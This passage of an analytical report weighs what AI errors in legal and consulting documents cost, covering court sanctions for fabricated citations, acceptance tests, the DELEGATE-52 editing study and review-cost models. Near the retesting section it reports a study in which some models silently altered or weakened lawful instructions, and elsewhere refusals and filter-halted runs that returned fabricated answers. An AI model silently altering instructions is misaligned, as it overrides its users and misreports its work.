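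After the brothers' lawyers asked for sanctions, Brigandi filed amended briefs that omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The judge, Mark Clarke, called this an attempted "coverup". When Deloitte corrected its report in Australia, it also removed invented references and kept its conclusions. This might be acceptable in a consultant's report, because the consultant may have other evidence, whereas a statement of law in a brief needs legal authority. In either case, someone has to check whether each claim that rested on a false source is still true.

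Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* breaks down the bill from the two court orders:

| Type of loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $15,500.00 | Brigandi |
| The brothers' legal fees, 85% share | $80,498.72 | Brigandi |
| The brothers' legal fees, 15% share | $14,205.66 | Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer |
| Total in money | $110,204.38 | |
| Dismissal of the claims | No figure | Couvrette's side |

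Clarke calculated the fine at $500 for each nonexistent case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, a formula that an Oregon appeals court had introduced that month. The fees came to about six times the fine. Clarke explained that lawyers weigh risks and rewards for a living, and that some might decide to pay a known price per fake citation rather than do the research.

Murphy's share is the most relevant to a firm that keeps a person "in the loop", because he was liable for $14,206 for exercising no oversight. Brigandi was not licensed to practise in Oregon, so he needed a local lawyer, Murphy, on the case. Murphy did not sign the briefs, and he only skimmed the first one, three days after Brigandi filed it. Clarke added that a local lawyer wouldn't ordinarily have to verify every citation, but would have to do more than lend a name to the paperwork.

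The lost case may have been worth much more than the fees. Couvrette had sought $12 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Clarke dismissed the claims with prejudice, which means that her side cannot bring them again. No court decided whether the claims had merit, so the full $12 million should not be counted as a loss. The dismissal cost her $600,000 if she had a 5% chance of winning the full sum, and nothing if she had no chance.

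Couvrette was also more complicated than a lawyer replacing a researcher with a chatbot. Clarke cited evidence that the lawyer's client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and her side never rebutted it. Brigandi has told the court that he never used AI. As of June 2026 he hadn't paid the fine, and in July the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case, so the amount paid could be smaller than the $110,204 Clarke ordered.

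### Jackson Hospital and the cost of cleaning up

In the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital & Clinic in Alabama, a lawyer filed a motion with invented quotations and inaccurate citations. Her firm has more than 1,600 lawyers, so it had plenty of people to check her work. After other parties had raised the problem, she filed two more documents with further errors. She first told the court that nobody had used generative AI to prepare the motion, then admitted that she had known someone had. *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the judge's opinion.

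The firm paid $55,721.20 to cover the legal fees that the hospital's side and a lender had asked for. It did not dispute the amount, and the judge decided not to sanction the firm. He publicly reprimanded the lawyer and removed her from the case. She also had to send his opinion to her clients, her opponents and the judge in every other case she was handling.

The firm then investigated the lawyer's other filings and supervised her cases. It wrote a new policy on checking citations and brought in an outside speaker to train its partners. The judge also ordered the firm to send his opinion and its policies to all its lawyers and get an acknowledgement from each.

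He didn't estimate the cost of any of that work, but a rough calculation suggests it could exceed the fees. If 1,600 lawyers each spent 15 minutes reading the documents, and the firm valued their time at $300 an hour, the reading alone would cost $120,000. Some of that time might otherwise have gone unbilled, so the true loss could be lower. The internal investigation and extra supervision would add to the cost.

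The firm had had an AI policy since June 2023, two years before the problem surfaced. The lawyer, who had taken the case as a favour to a friend, blamed inexperience in that area of law and too little time. As in the Deloitte case, there is no sign in the opinion that the firm had cut the people who would have checked the work. They were there, but apparently nobody was required to check it. Under the new policy, every lawyer must check the citations in a filing or confirm that a colleague on the case has done so.

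### Whether anyone has paid more

In June 2026, OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* described the Couvrette sum as the highest penalty so far. By then, the law firm Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* had reported a higher total, $116,315.09, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee.

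That total seems to rest on a misreading of the order. Dinsmore counts a punitive fine of $45,000 for each of two lawyers, made up of $15,000 for each of three appeals. But the order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), requires each lawyer to pay $15,000 "for the proceedings in this court in all three appeals". The fines therefore come to $30,000. Adding Dinsmore's figure of $26,315 for the other side's fees brings the total to about $56,000. UIC Law Library puts the fees at over $30,000, which would make the total a little more than $60,000. Either total puts the case well below Couvrette.

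*Whiting* may not belong in a list of AI errors. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI. The court held that lawyers must read and verify whatever they cite, however they obtained it.

Couvrette still had the largest sum of the American entries in Charlotin's database when Vaquill AI checked on 10 October 2026. A Florida case, *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, was second, with $85,567.75 in fees. Orders since the summer have been smaller. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York lawyer who lost the case as a sanction and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. In Canada, the highest known sum as of June was C$31,150, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations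 hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The lawyer owed it to the Law Society of Ontario, the regulator, for the cost of the proceedings.

### The typical penalty

Most lawyers caught filing a false citation pay far less. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median of those was $3,000. Couvrette cost about 37 times that. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a recent Delaware order close to the median, with sanctions of $3,000 against two lawyers.

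The median combines fines with awards of the other side's legal fees, so it isn't purely a penalty. It also leaves out the 429 entries without a dollar figure. Some of those lawyers received only a warning, while others may have faced a suspension or a fee award that the court had yet to calculate. If the missing figures were all zero, the median for the whole group would be zero.

The gap between $3,000 and $110,000 comes partly from the number of errors and whether the court made the lawyer pay the other side's fees. Much of the rest depends on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the errors. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, the Oregon formula produced a fine of at least $16,500 for one brief, but the court capped it at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had given a detailed explanation and set up new office procedures. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals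 court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

For some lawyers, suspension is a heavier penalty than the money they have to pay. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months, citing their repeated lack of candour. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising in that federal district for three months and removed both him and his firm from the case. The lawyer and firm also had to pay more than $47,000 in fees. A suspended lawyer loses income and may have to hand clients to a competitor, but courts do not include those losses in their orders.

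### A ledger of losses

A bad document can cause a firm several kinds of loss, and only some of them have reliable figures.

| Type of loss | Documented case | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Deloitte, Australia | Last instalment of an A$440,000 fee | The firm |
| Penalty | Couvrette | $15,500 | The lawyer |
| The other side's fees | Couvrette | $94,704 | Both lawyers |
| The other side's fees | Jackson Hospital | $55,721 | The firm |
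| Cost of the proceedings | Law Society of Ontario | C$31,150 | The lawyer |
| Lost case | Couvrette | Unknown; the claim was for $12 million | The client |
| Suspension | *Rivera* | Three months' work in one district; no figure | The lawyer |
| Rework | Jackson Hospital | No figure | The firm |
| Lost clients | None with a figure | Unknown | The firm |

Most of the precise figures are for losses that a court had to calculate. There are no figures for rework and lost clients because firms have little reason to publish them and may not know them. A client who has lost confidence in a consultant, for example, can hire someone else next time without explaining why.

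Those missing rows could easily be the largest. Suppose the consulting firm with the warehouse client sends out a report with an invented freight figure, and the client notices. The firm refunds $15,000, the last quarter of its $60,000 fee, and spends $6,000 redoing the analysis (60 hours at $100 an hour). If it also has a one-in-five chance of losing a client worth $200,000 in future profit, the expected loss is another $40,000, almost twice the other two costs together. These numbers are hypothetical, but a firm can replace them with its own, since it knows its fees and roughly what each client is worth.

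Some of the burden falls on people who never chose to use AI. Couvrette's brothers had to pay lawyers to search for cases that didn't exist, and they will recover the money only if Brigandi and Murphy pay. Courts also lose time to these errors. In *Whiting*, the judges had to check each citation themselves, and Meagan Flynn, the chief justice of Oregon's Supreme Court, said dealing with fabricated arguments comes "at the expense of other cases". In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms had to pay $31,100 toward such costs, including $26,100 for the special master, a person the court had appointed to handle part of the proceedings.

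A firm may owe compensation to someone who relied on an error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer to a customer.

A fair assessment of what AI errors cost would compare them with the cost of human errors. If errors by a firm's staff used to cost $50,000 a year and errors by its AI system cost $60,000, the replacement has added $10,000 in annual losses. The firm still saves money overall if the AI saves more than $10,000 a year after the cost of checking. Neither annual error figure can be worked out from the published cases.

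### EY's average loss of $4.4 million

In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives about losses from AI-related risks, the accounting and consulting firm EY put the average at $4.4 million per company. That is far more than the median court payment of $3,000, which seems to suggest that the public cases are only a small part of the damage.

Errors in AI-written documents may well be costly, but EY's figure can't show it, because EY asked about AI-related risks in general. Executives most often reported breaches of AI regulations, harm to the company's sustainability goals, and biased output. An invented reference in a client report might count as an AI-related risk, but so would a data centre's electricity use if it pushed a company past its emissions target, and EY's average doesn't separate the two.

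The companies were also very large, with annual revenue above $1 billion, so $4.4 million is less than 0.44% of a year's revenue for any of them. A law firm with ten employees can't estimate its own losses by applying that percentage to its revenue, because there is no reason to expect such losses to be proportional to revenue.

EY's number also relies on executives' estimates of their companies' losses, and an executive who oversees AI doesn't necessarily know what a faulty document cost the sales department. A few very large losses can pull an average far above what most companies experienced. EY sells advice on managing AI risk, which gives it an interest in a large number, though that doesn't make the survey wrong.

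To estimate the cost of document errors, a survey would have to ask about them separately: how many faulty documents reached a client or a court, what the firm refunded or paid, how many hours it spent on corrections, and which clients left.

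## Testing the AI on the firm's own work before handing it over

Before a firm cuts any jobs, it can estimate how many faulty documents an AI system will produce, though the cost of a faulty document is hard to predict. To make the estimate, the firm runs an acceptance test, in which it gives the system work with known right answers and checks the results against a standard set beforehand. Published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, help a firm choose which systems to try, but they don't replace the acceptance test because they don't use the firm's own documents, templates or clients.

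### Setting up the test

The consulting firm with the warehouse client would start by writing down what makes a report correct. Graders can check whether every rent and freight figure matches its source, and whether every cited document exists and supports the sentence that cites it. "Accurate and well argued" is harder to grade because it is so vague that two graders could read it differently. The firm should also weight errors by the harm they do.

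Some of the criteria should cover knock-on changes. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test built on scientific manuscripts, measures whether an AI system that changes one fact also updates the statements that depend on it. In the warehouse report, a new rent figure should change the total cost and perhaps the recommendation, but not the freight forecast.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Failed attempts may still be useful, since even a score of 90% counts as a failure. Many accountants might also miss that threshold, so the firm should grade its staff by the same scheme.

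The checks themselves need a test. In *RevGuard* (2026), an experiment on document editing, a program first confirmed that the checks for each task rejected a version with a planted fault and accepted the intended edit. A firm can do something similar by changing a digit in an old report and seeing whether its graders notice. (If the grader is another AI model, it needs the same trial.)

Next, the firm should draw past cases at random from, say, last year's reports, because a manager who picks them by hand will tend to pick the tidy ones. For each case, it gathers the material that the analyst had at the start and removes the finished report and any email that reveals the answer. The finished report may be wrong, so an expert has to check it before the firm treats it as the right answer.

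The firm should also set some cases aside for a final test. If a team keeps rewording its instructions until the AI passes on 50 cases, it has shown only that the instructions work for those 50. *RevGuard* kept the documents for its final test separate from those used in development, and it used the first attempt at each task as the main result. A firm that reruns failed cases until they pass will get an inflated score, unless it can also spot and rerun failures in daily use.

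### Testing under the conditions of the real job

The firm should test the AI with the same model, instructions, software and file access it will have in daily use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, found no controlled comparison that separates a model's ability from what the software around it adds. A good result in one product may therefore not carry over to another. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a test on programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks in two software environments, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in a third.

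A model's test score also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has safeguards that make it decline some questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones it had declined, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A firm with no second model to fall back on should count refusals as failures, since a person will have to do the tasks the model declines.

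If the firm will put 500 documents through the system on the last day of each month, the test should include a batch of that size. Some failures come from the software rather than the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 58 failed runs of one agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the run, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A firm that counted finished documents would have recorded all 26 as successes.

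### Measuring the staff on the same cases

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) grades attempts to rewrite part of a program that kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, while senior engineers scored 89 and 96.

The firm should therefore give the same cases to the staff whose work it plans to hand over, and have them work as they normally do. Each case should go to someone who didn't work on it the first time, and the graders shouldn't know which reports came from the AI.

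Staff who know the test may decide their jobs will probably take more care than usual, which would make the old process look better than it was. The firm can correct for this by using the expert's earlier check of finished reports, which measured the old process under ordinary conditions. If she found a serious error in 12 of 300 reports, then about 4% of the reports the firm used to send to clients contained one. The graders should likewise assess the AI's reports after whatever review the firm intends to keep.

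### Twenty edits in a row: DELEGATE-52

An AI system that handles a single edit well may still damage a document over many edits. In April 2026 researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, an experiment that measured this damage across 52 professional domains, including coding, crystallography and music notation. It used 310 work environments, each with a document, a set of editing tasks and irrelevant files like those in a real folder.

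Having experts grade every edit would have been very expensive, so the researchers wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. The first might tell a model to split a list of expenses into one file per category, and the second to merge the files in the original order. A perfect model would return the original document after this round trip. Software built for each domain compared the result with the original and scored the match from 0 to 100%. The model received each instruction in a fresh session, with no memory of the earlier ones. Ten round trips took twenty interactions.

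The researchers tested 19 models. The best three, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, had corrupted about 25% of the documents' content on average by the end. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives a range of 19–34% for strong models. Python code was the exception, with an average loss below 1%.

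About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models usually kept the content but introduced errors into it. Those errors are harder for a reviewer to catch, because a missing table is easier to notice than a wrong number in a complete one.

Long documents fared worse, and the gap widened with more interactions. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 had kept 97.3% of the content intact in documents of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 90.1% in documents of 10,000 tokens. By the end, the figures were 91.4% and 59.9%. Irrelevant files made almost no difference after two interactions, but removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. A firm that tests an AI system on two-page documents, with no irrelevant files in the folder,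 will miss both effects.

The researchers also gave four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools didn't help. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3% with them, about three points lower than without.

### Why short tests mislead

GPT 5, an older OpenAI model, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost level after two interactions but nearly 16 points apart after twenty.

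| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Forecast for 20, if every round trip did equal damage | Measured score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |

The forecasts use the usual formula for compounding. If a document keeps 94.3% of its content in one round trip, and each later trip keeps the same share of what is left, then after ten trips it keeps

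0.943 × 0.943 × … (ten times) = 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.556

or 55.6%. GPT 5.4 did much better than that. The forecasts were too low for all three models, and they put GPT 5 slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, which is the wrong order.

The formula assumes that every document faces the same risk on every trip, whatever happened before. It may fail partly because some documents are much harder than others. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% on each trip. The average after one trip is still 94.3%, but after ten it is 64.9%, because the easy half is intact. If only a quarter are hard and lose 22.8% on each trip, the average after ten is 76.9%. GPT 5.4's measured 71.5% lies between the two.

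The large failures show the same pattern. After two interactions, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one ten-point drop. If those drops occurred independently and at a constant rate, about 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but the measured share was 55.2%.

So the errors were not independent, which here made the average better than the formula predicts. But a better average does little for a client whose document is one of the hard ones. The firm should check how the scores are spread and which kinds of document score badly, since it could leave those to its staff.

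A wrong figure at the start of a research task can spoil everything built on it, whereas one bad edit in a round trip damages part of a document. Wang and colleagues also traced the errors in 95 failed agent runs and found that the typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact percentages may be off. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake.

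To find the error rate of a long job, a firm therefore has to run the whole job, from the first search to the finished report, and grade the result. It can't calculate that rate by multiplying the error rates of the steps.

### Objections to the experiment

The main objection is that the result for tools reflects the software the researchers chose. The programmer Simon Willison raised it in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He pointed out that the basic file tools made a model read a whole file and write it all out again. Modern coding agents have commands that replace only the passage that needs to change. Another developer in the discussion doubted that such commands are more accurate than rewriting the whole file.

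Microsoft accepts much of this criticism. In its follow-up, it describes the experiment as a stress test and says the tools don't represent products built for a specific kind of work, which can reduce the damage by checking their own output. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such products and doesn't say how much they reduce the damage. A firm can find out by running its own long cases in the product it plans to buy.

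The round trips are artificial too, since hardly anyone asks for an edit and then its reversal ten times over. The method also excludes work that can't be reversed, such as shortening a report or improving its style. A high score shows that the content survived, but the first edit may still have been poor. The models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which probably made those edits easier to undo and the score too high. The experiment also has no human baseline, although people who had to reorganise the same file twenty times would make mistakes as well.

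Other tests suggest that the basic finding isn't an artefact of the method. *DocOps* (2026) had agents edit files in their original formats, without round trips, and they still performed substantially worse when a task required them to track more steps or preserve a file's structure.

### What later models change

Newer models have since superseded all 19, so the 25% figure is not an estimate for a system a firm would buy in December 2026. Progress was fast even among those 19. OpenAI's GPT 4o, from November 2024, finished at 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, from sixteen months later, reached 71.5%.

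Newer models have continued to score higher. On Every's programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5 and its successor scored 63. Claude Fable 5 then scored 91, which is within the range of the human engineers. In September 2026, the analyst firm Signal65 ran its own tests, partly on finding and combining facts from documents. Claude Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer weighted errors than Claude Opus 5.

AI still does much worse on long or demanding jobs than on short ones. In *SWE-Nexus*, twelve models completed an average of 55.2% of the programming tasks with the smallest scope and 7.4% of those with the largest. Even with four attempts at each of the largest tasks, they completed only 10.2%. The good result for Python in DELEGATE-52 offers a software firm only limited reassurance, because keeping code intact is easier than completing a large change to it.

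Published scores differ so much between kinds of work that a firm can't use them to predict how well AI will handle its own documents. Someone who saw Fable 5 match senior engineers on one task may well be wrong to assume that it could prepare tax returns. Ruling out AI editing for good after reading about DELEGATE-52 in the spring may well have been a mistake too, by now.

### How many cases the test needs

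Suppose the AI gets through 300 test cases without a single error. Its true error rate could still be about 1%.

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that gets 1% of documents wrong would therefore pass a test of 300 documents without an error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians commonly use 5% as the cut-off for ruling out an error rate, which gives the rule of three: after n cases without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n.

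| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a month in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The middle column gives upper limits on the error rate, and the true rate may be far lower. But a manager who has watched the AI get 30 reports right has very weak evidence for cutting the team that writes 10,000 a month. One error in the 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

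The rule works only if the cases are a random sample of the real work and the errors are independent. DELEGATE-52 gives reason to doubt that the errors are independent. If the 300 reports come from ten templates, and the AI either handles a template well or doesn't, the test is closer to one with ten cases. Rare kinds of work need a separate count, because if 30 of the 300 reports involve leases abroad, the test can't rule out a 10% error rate on those.

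The rule also assumes that the graders notice every error. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 2%.

Comparing the AI with the staff takes even more cases. If the staff make six errors in 300 cases and the AI makes three, the difference could easily be chance. Having both do the same cases helps, because the firm can look at the ones that only one side got wrong. Even so, the firm would probably need a couple of thousand cases to show that an error rate of 1% really is lower than one of 2%.

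For some errors, no affordable test is large enough. To show that an AI handling 10,000 documents a month will make a disastrous error in no more than ten of them, a firm has to test it on 3,000 cases without finding one. At 20 minutes each, grading those cases would take 1,000 hours. A small consultancy that writes 40 reports a year doesn't have that many cases, and if the AI got all 40 right, its error rate could still be about 7%. Such a firm can use a test to reject a bad system, but not to show that a good one is safe to use without checking its work.

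### Testing again after every update

A test result applies only to the system the firm tested. If the supplier replaces the model, or the firm changes the instructions, the tools or the kind of document, the firm should repeat the test before using the system for real work. Repeating the test costs less than running it the first time because the firm already has the cases, the right answers and the staff's scores.

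A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily better at every part of the job. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business instructions, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 changed or weakened the instruction without flagging it in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, and the other 13 models together in 5.8%. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells AI models to businesses and so has a commercial interest in how competitors' models perform. The study compared different models and doesn't show whether earlier versions of Claude behaved better. But a firm that switched models because of a higher benchmark score could start sending out contracts with altered terms, and a test that graded only style and arithmetic would miss the change.

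Each time the firm repeats the test, it should compare the results case by case as well as on average. Even if the new version makes six errors in 300 cases where the old one made nine, all six may be in reports that the old version got right. Reviewers who have learned where the old version went wrong will then be looking in the wrong places.

The firm should add recent cases each time it retests the AI, because its work changes and its team will have adjusted the instructions to suit the old cases. It can't do this if the supplier changes the model without telling it, so before signing the contract it should ask for notice of updates and the right to keep the old version running until the new one passes the test.

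## Deciding how much of the AI's work people should check

An acceptance test estimates how often an AI system gets a document wrong. The firm then has to decide what share of the documents people should check. Checking too many may cost as much as employing the staff the AI replaced, while checking too few will leave errors for clients and courts to find.

### Four ways to review the work

A firm that reviews none of the AI's work pays nothing for checking, but it hears about errors only when somebody complains. That can be sensible for an internal meeting summary, where a mistake does little harm and people who attended will probably notice it.

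A sampling audit costs a little more and lets the firm estimate its error rate. It suits large volumes of documents that are cheap to correct afterward, because most of the errors will have reached someone by the time of the audit.

Selective review stops errors before release and spends reviewers' time on the documents most likely to contain them. But it depends on ranking documents by risk, and if the ranking is poor, reviewers check the wrong ones.

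Full review doesn't require ranking the documents first, so it suits a new system or documents in which any error could be very expensive. But it costs the most, and a reviewer who opens dozens of correct documents for every faulty one may stop reading closely.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a document contains an error, L the loss if the error gets out, and c the cost of a check. The catch rate, k, is the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the firm pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − k) × L. The check is therefore worth its price when

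p × k × L > c

If 2% of documents contain an error, reviewers find 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $400, checking a document saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $400 = $5.60. The firm should check the documents if each check costs less than that.

Factories have used a simpler version for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later. Otherwise it should inspect none. In one of his examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting almost $18 per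 television.

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every bad part, so k is 1. It leads a firm to inspect either every part or none because it treats all parts as equally likely to be bad. Selective review can do better when some documents are more likely to contain errors, or would cause larger losses if wrong, and the firm can tell which ones.

The review rule also leaves out the cost of correcting an error that a reviewer catches, so L should be the loss avoided minus that cost. L should include clients' losses too, even if the firm doesn't bear them. The rule also leaves out the chance that a reviewer will change a right answer to a wrong one. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, the AI alone was right 92.7% of the time. Sending some cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall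 accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

A reviewer can spend two minutes on a document or twenty, but the rule treats a check as a fixed task. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an error remains unfound falls steadily with time. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. The best check lasts about four minutes at an error rate of 2% and about twelve minutes at 10%.

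In Lijo's model, as long as the AI's error rate stays above 0.85%, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking a better AI, and the same 0.85% of documents still go out with an error. The work gets faster, but the client sees fewer errors only once the AI is good enough to need no checking. This result depends on the shape of the search curve, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly, or fails, under other assumptions. Still, it is a reason not to expect an upgrade to improve what clients receive if the firm cuts its checking at the same time.

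### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A firm sends out 10,000 documents a month and loses $400 on each one that contains an error. Its old team costs $60,000 a month, and 1% of the documents still contain an error after the team checks them. Those 100 errors cost $40,000, so the old process costs $100,000 a month.

An AI system can do the same work for $5,000 a month, with errors in 2% of documents. If no one checks its work, the 200 errors cost $80,000, which brings the monthly total to $85,000. The firm saves $15,000 a month even though it sends out twice as many faulty documents.

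Now suppose a person checks every document for $4 each and finds 70% of the errors. The checks cost $40,000, and the 60 errors that get through cost $24,000. With the $5,000 cost of the AI, the total is $69,000.

Selective review is cheaper still if the firm can accurately rank its documents by risk. Suppose the riskiest 30% hold 80% of the errors. Checking those 3,000 documents costs $12,000 and catches 112 of their 160 errors. The remaining 88 errors cost $35,200, and the total is $52,200. This process costs about half as much as the old team and lets fewer errors through.

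In the riskiest 3,000 documents, the error rate is 5.3%, and a $4 check saves about $15 on average. In the other 7,000, the error rate is 0.57%, and the same check saves only $1.60, which is less than it costs.

Most of the benefit comes from the ranking. If the firm picked its 30% at random, the total would be $80,200, barely better than no review.

### A rare error that costs $2 million

Suppose the AI also makes a $2 million error once in every 500,000 documents, such as putting the wrong party's name on a large guarantee. The old team would never have made this error. The risk ranking can't detect it, so the affected documents are always among the 70% that nobody checks.

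At 10,000 documents a month, the expected loss is 10,000 ÷ 500,000 × $2 million = $40,000 a month. Selective review prevents none of this loss, while full review prevents 70% of it, leaving $12,000 a month.

| Process | Monthly cost with ordinary errors only | Monthly cost with the rare error added |
|---|---|---|
| Old team | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| AI, no review | $85,000 | $125,000 |
| AI, riskiest 30% reviewed | $52,200 | $92,200 |
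| AI, full review | $69,000 | $81,000 |

Unchecked AI is now the most expensive option, and full review has overtaken selective review.

The firm is unlikely to notice this in its accounts. An error that occurs once in 500,000 documents turns up about once every 50 months, so the firm has only about a 21% chance of seeing one in a given year. In a year without one, selective review costs $52,200 a month, and full review appears to waste another $16,800 a month. The loss from errors averages $40,000 a month, but it comes all at once. A bank with hundreds of such processes might treat that average as a running cost, but a single error would bankrupt a firm with $1 million in reserves.

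Testing won't settle how often the error occurs, though the choice between selective and full review depends on it. By the rule of three, the firm would need 1.5 million documents without such an error, over twelve years of work, to show that it happens less than once in 500,000. If the error occurred once in a million documents, selective review would again be cheaper, at $72,200 against $75,000 for full review. Selective review would also be cheaper if reviewers caught fewer than about 42% of these errors, which is possible because an error that a risk ranking misses may be hard for a person to spot too.

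A firm in this position can rank documents by what an error would cost as well as by how likely one is. If it can recognise the 500 low-risk documents a month in which a $2 million mistake is possible, it can add those to the 3,000 it already reviews. To recognise them, it only needs to know that a document is a guarantee for a large sum, not why the AI might fail on it. The extra checks cost $2,000 and bring the total to about $65,400, less than either full or selective review.

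### Equal accuracy, unequal review: the READY study

The invented firm's ranking was very good. Real rankings often start from the confidence an AI system states in its own answers, which is much more informative for some systems than for others.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and gives its confidence as a percentage.

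READY has three phases. The researchers first run each system on all the cases and grade its answers. They then use half the cases to look for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. Each policy sets a confidence cut-off, and the firm accepts answers above it and sends the rest to a person. Finally, they test the chosen cut-off, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualifies only if the lower end of the plausible range for its reliability, not just the best estimate, reaches the target.

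OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At an 80% target, GPT-5.4 needed 59.2% and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A firm that chose between the two by accuracy alone could pay for about a third more review at the 76% target.

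Both rankings were far weaker than the one in the invented example. Chatrath and colleagues' figures imply that the half of cases in which Sonnet 5 was least confident contained about 70% of its errors, and for GPT-5.4 the share was about 62%. If the invented firm reviewed the lower half, its monthly cost before counting the rare error would be about $65,800 with a ranking like Sonnet 5's and $70,300 with one like GPT-5.4's, compared with $69,000 for full review. These sums are only an illustration, because the clinical audits are a different and harder kind of work, but they show that a mediocre ranking can greatly reduce or eliminate the savings from selective review.

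The review rates also depend on how accurate human reviewers are assumed to be. No clinician reviewed cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end up right, however hard they were. When they lowered that figure to 80%, the average review rate across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Sonnet 5's result at 76% is fairly robust to this assumption, because its policy would still qualify if reviewers got only about 68% of their cases right. GPT-5.4's policy would need reviewers to get about 81% right.

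The 76% reliability target was also modest, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and the AI systems reached it or came close without human help. At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that a firm using those models for this kind of work could combine high reliability with a small review team.

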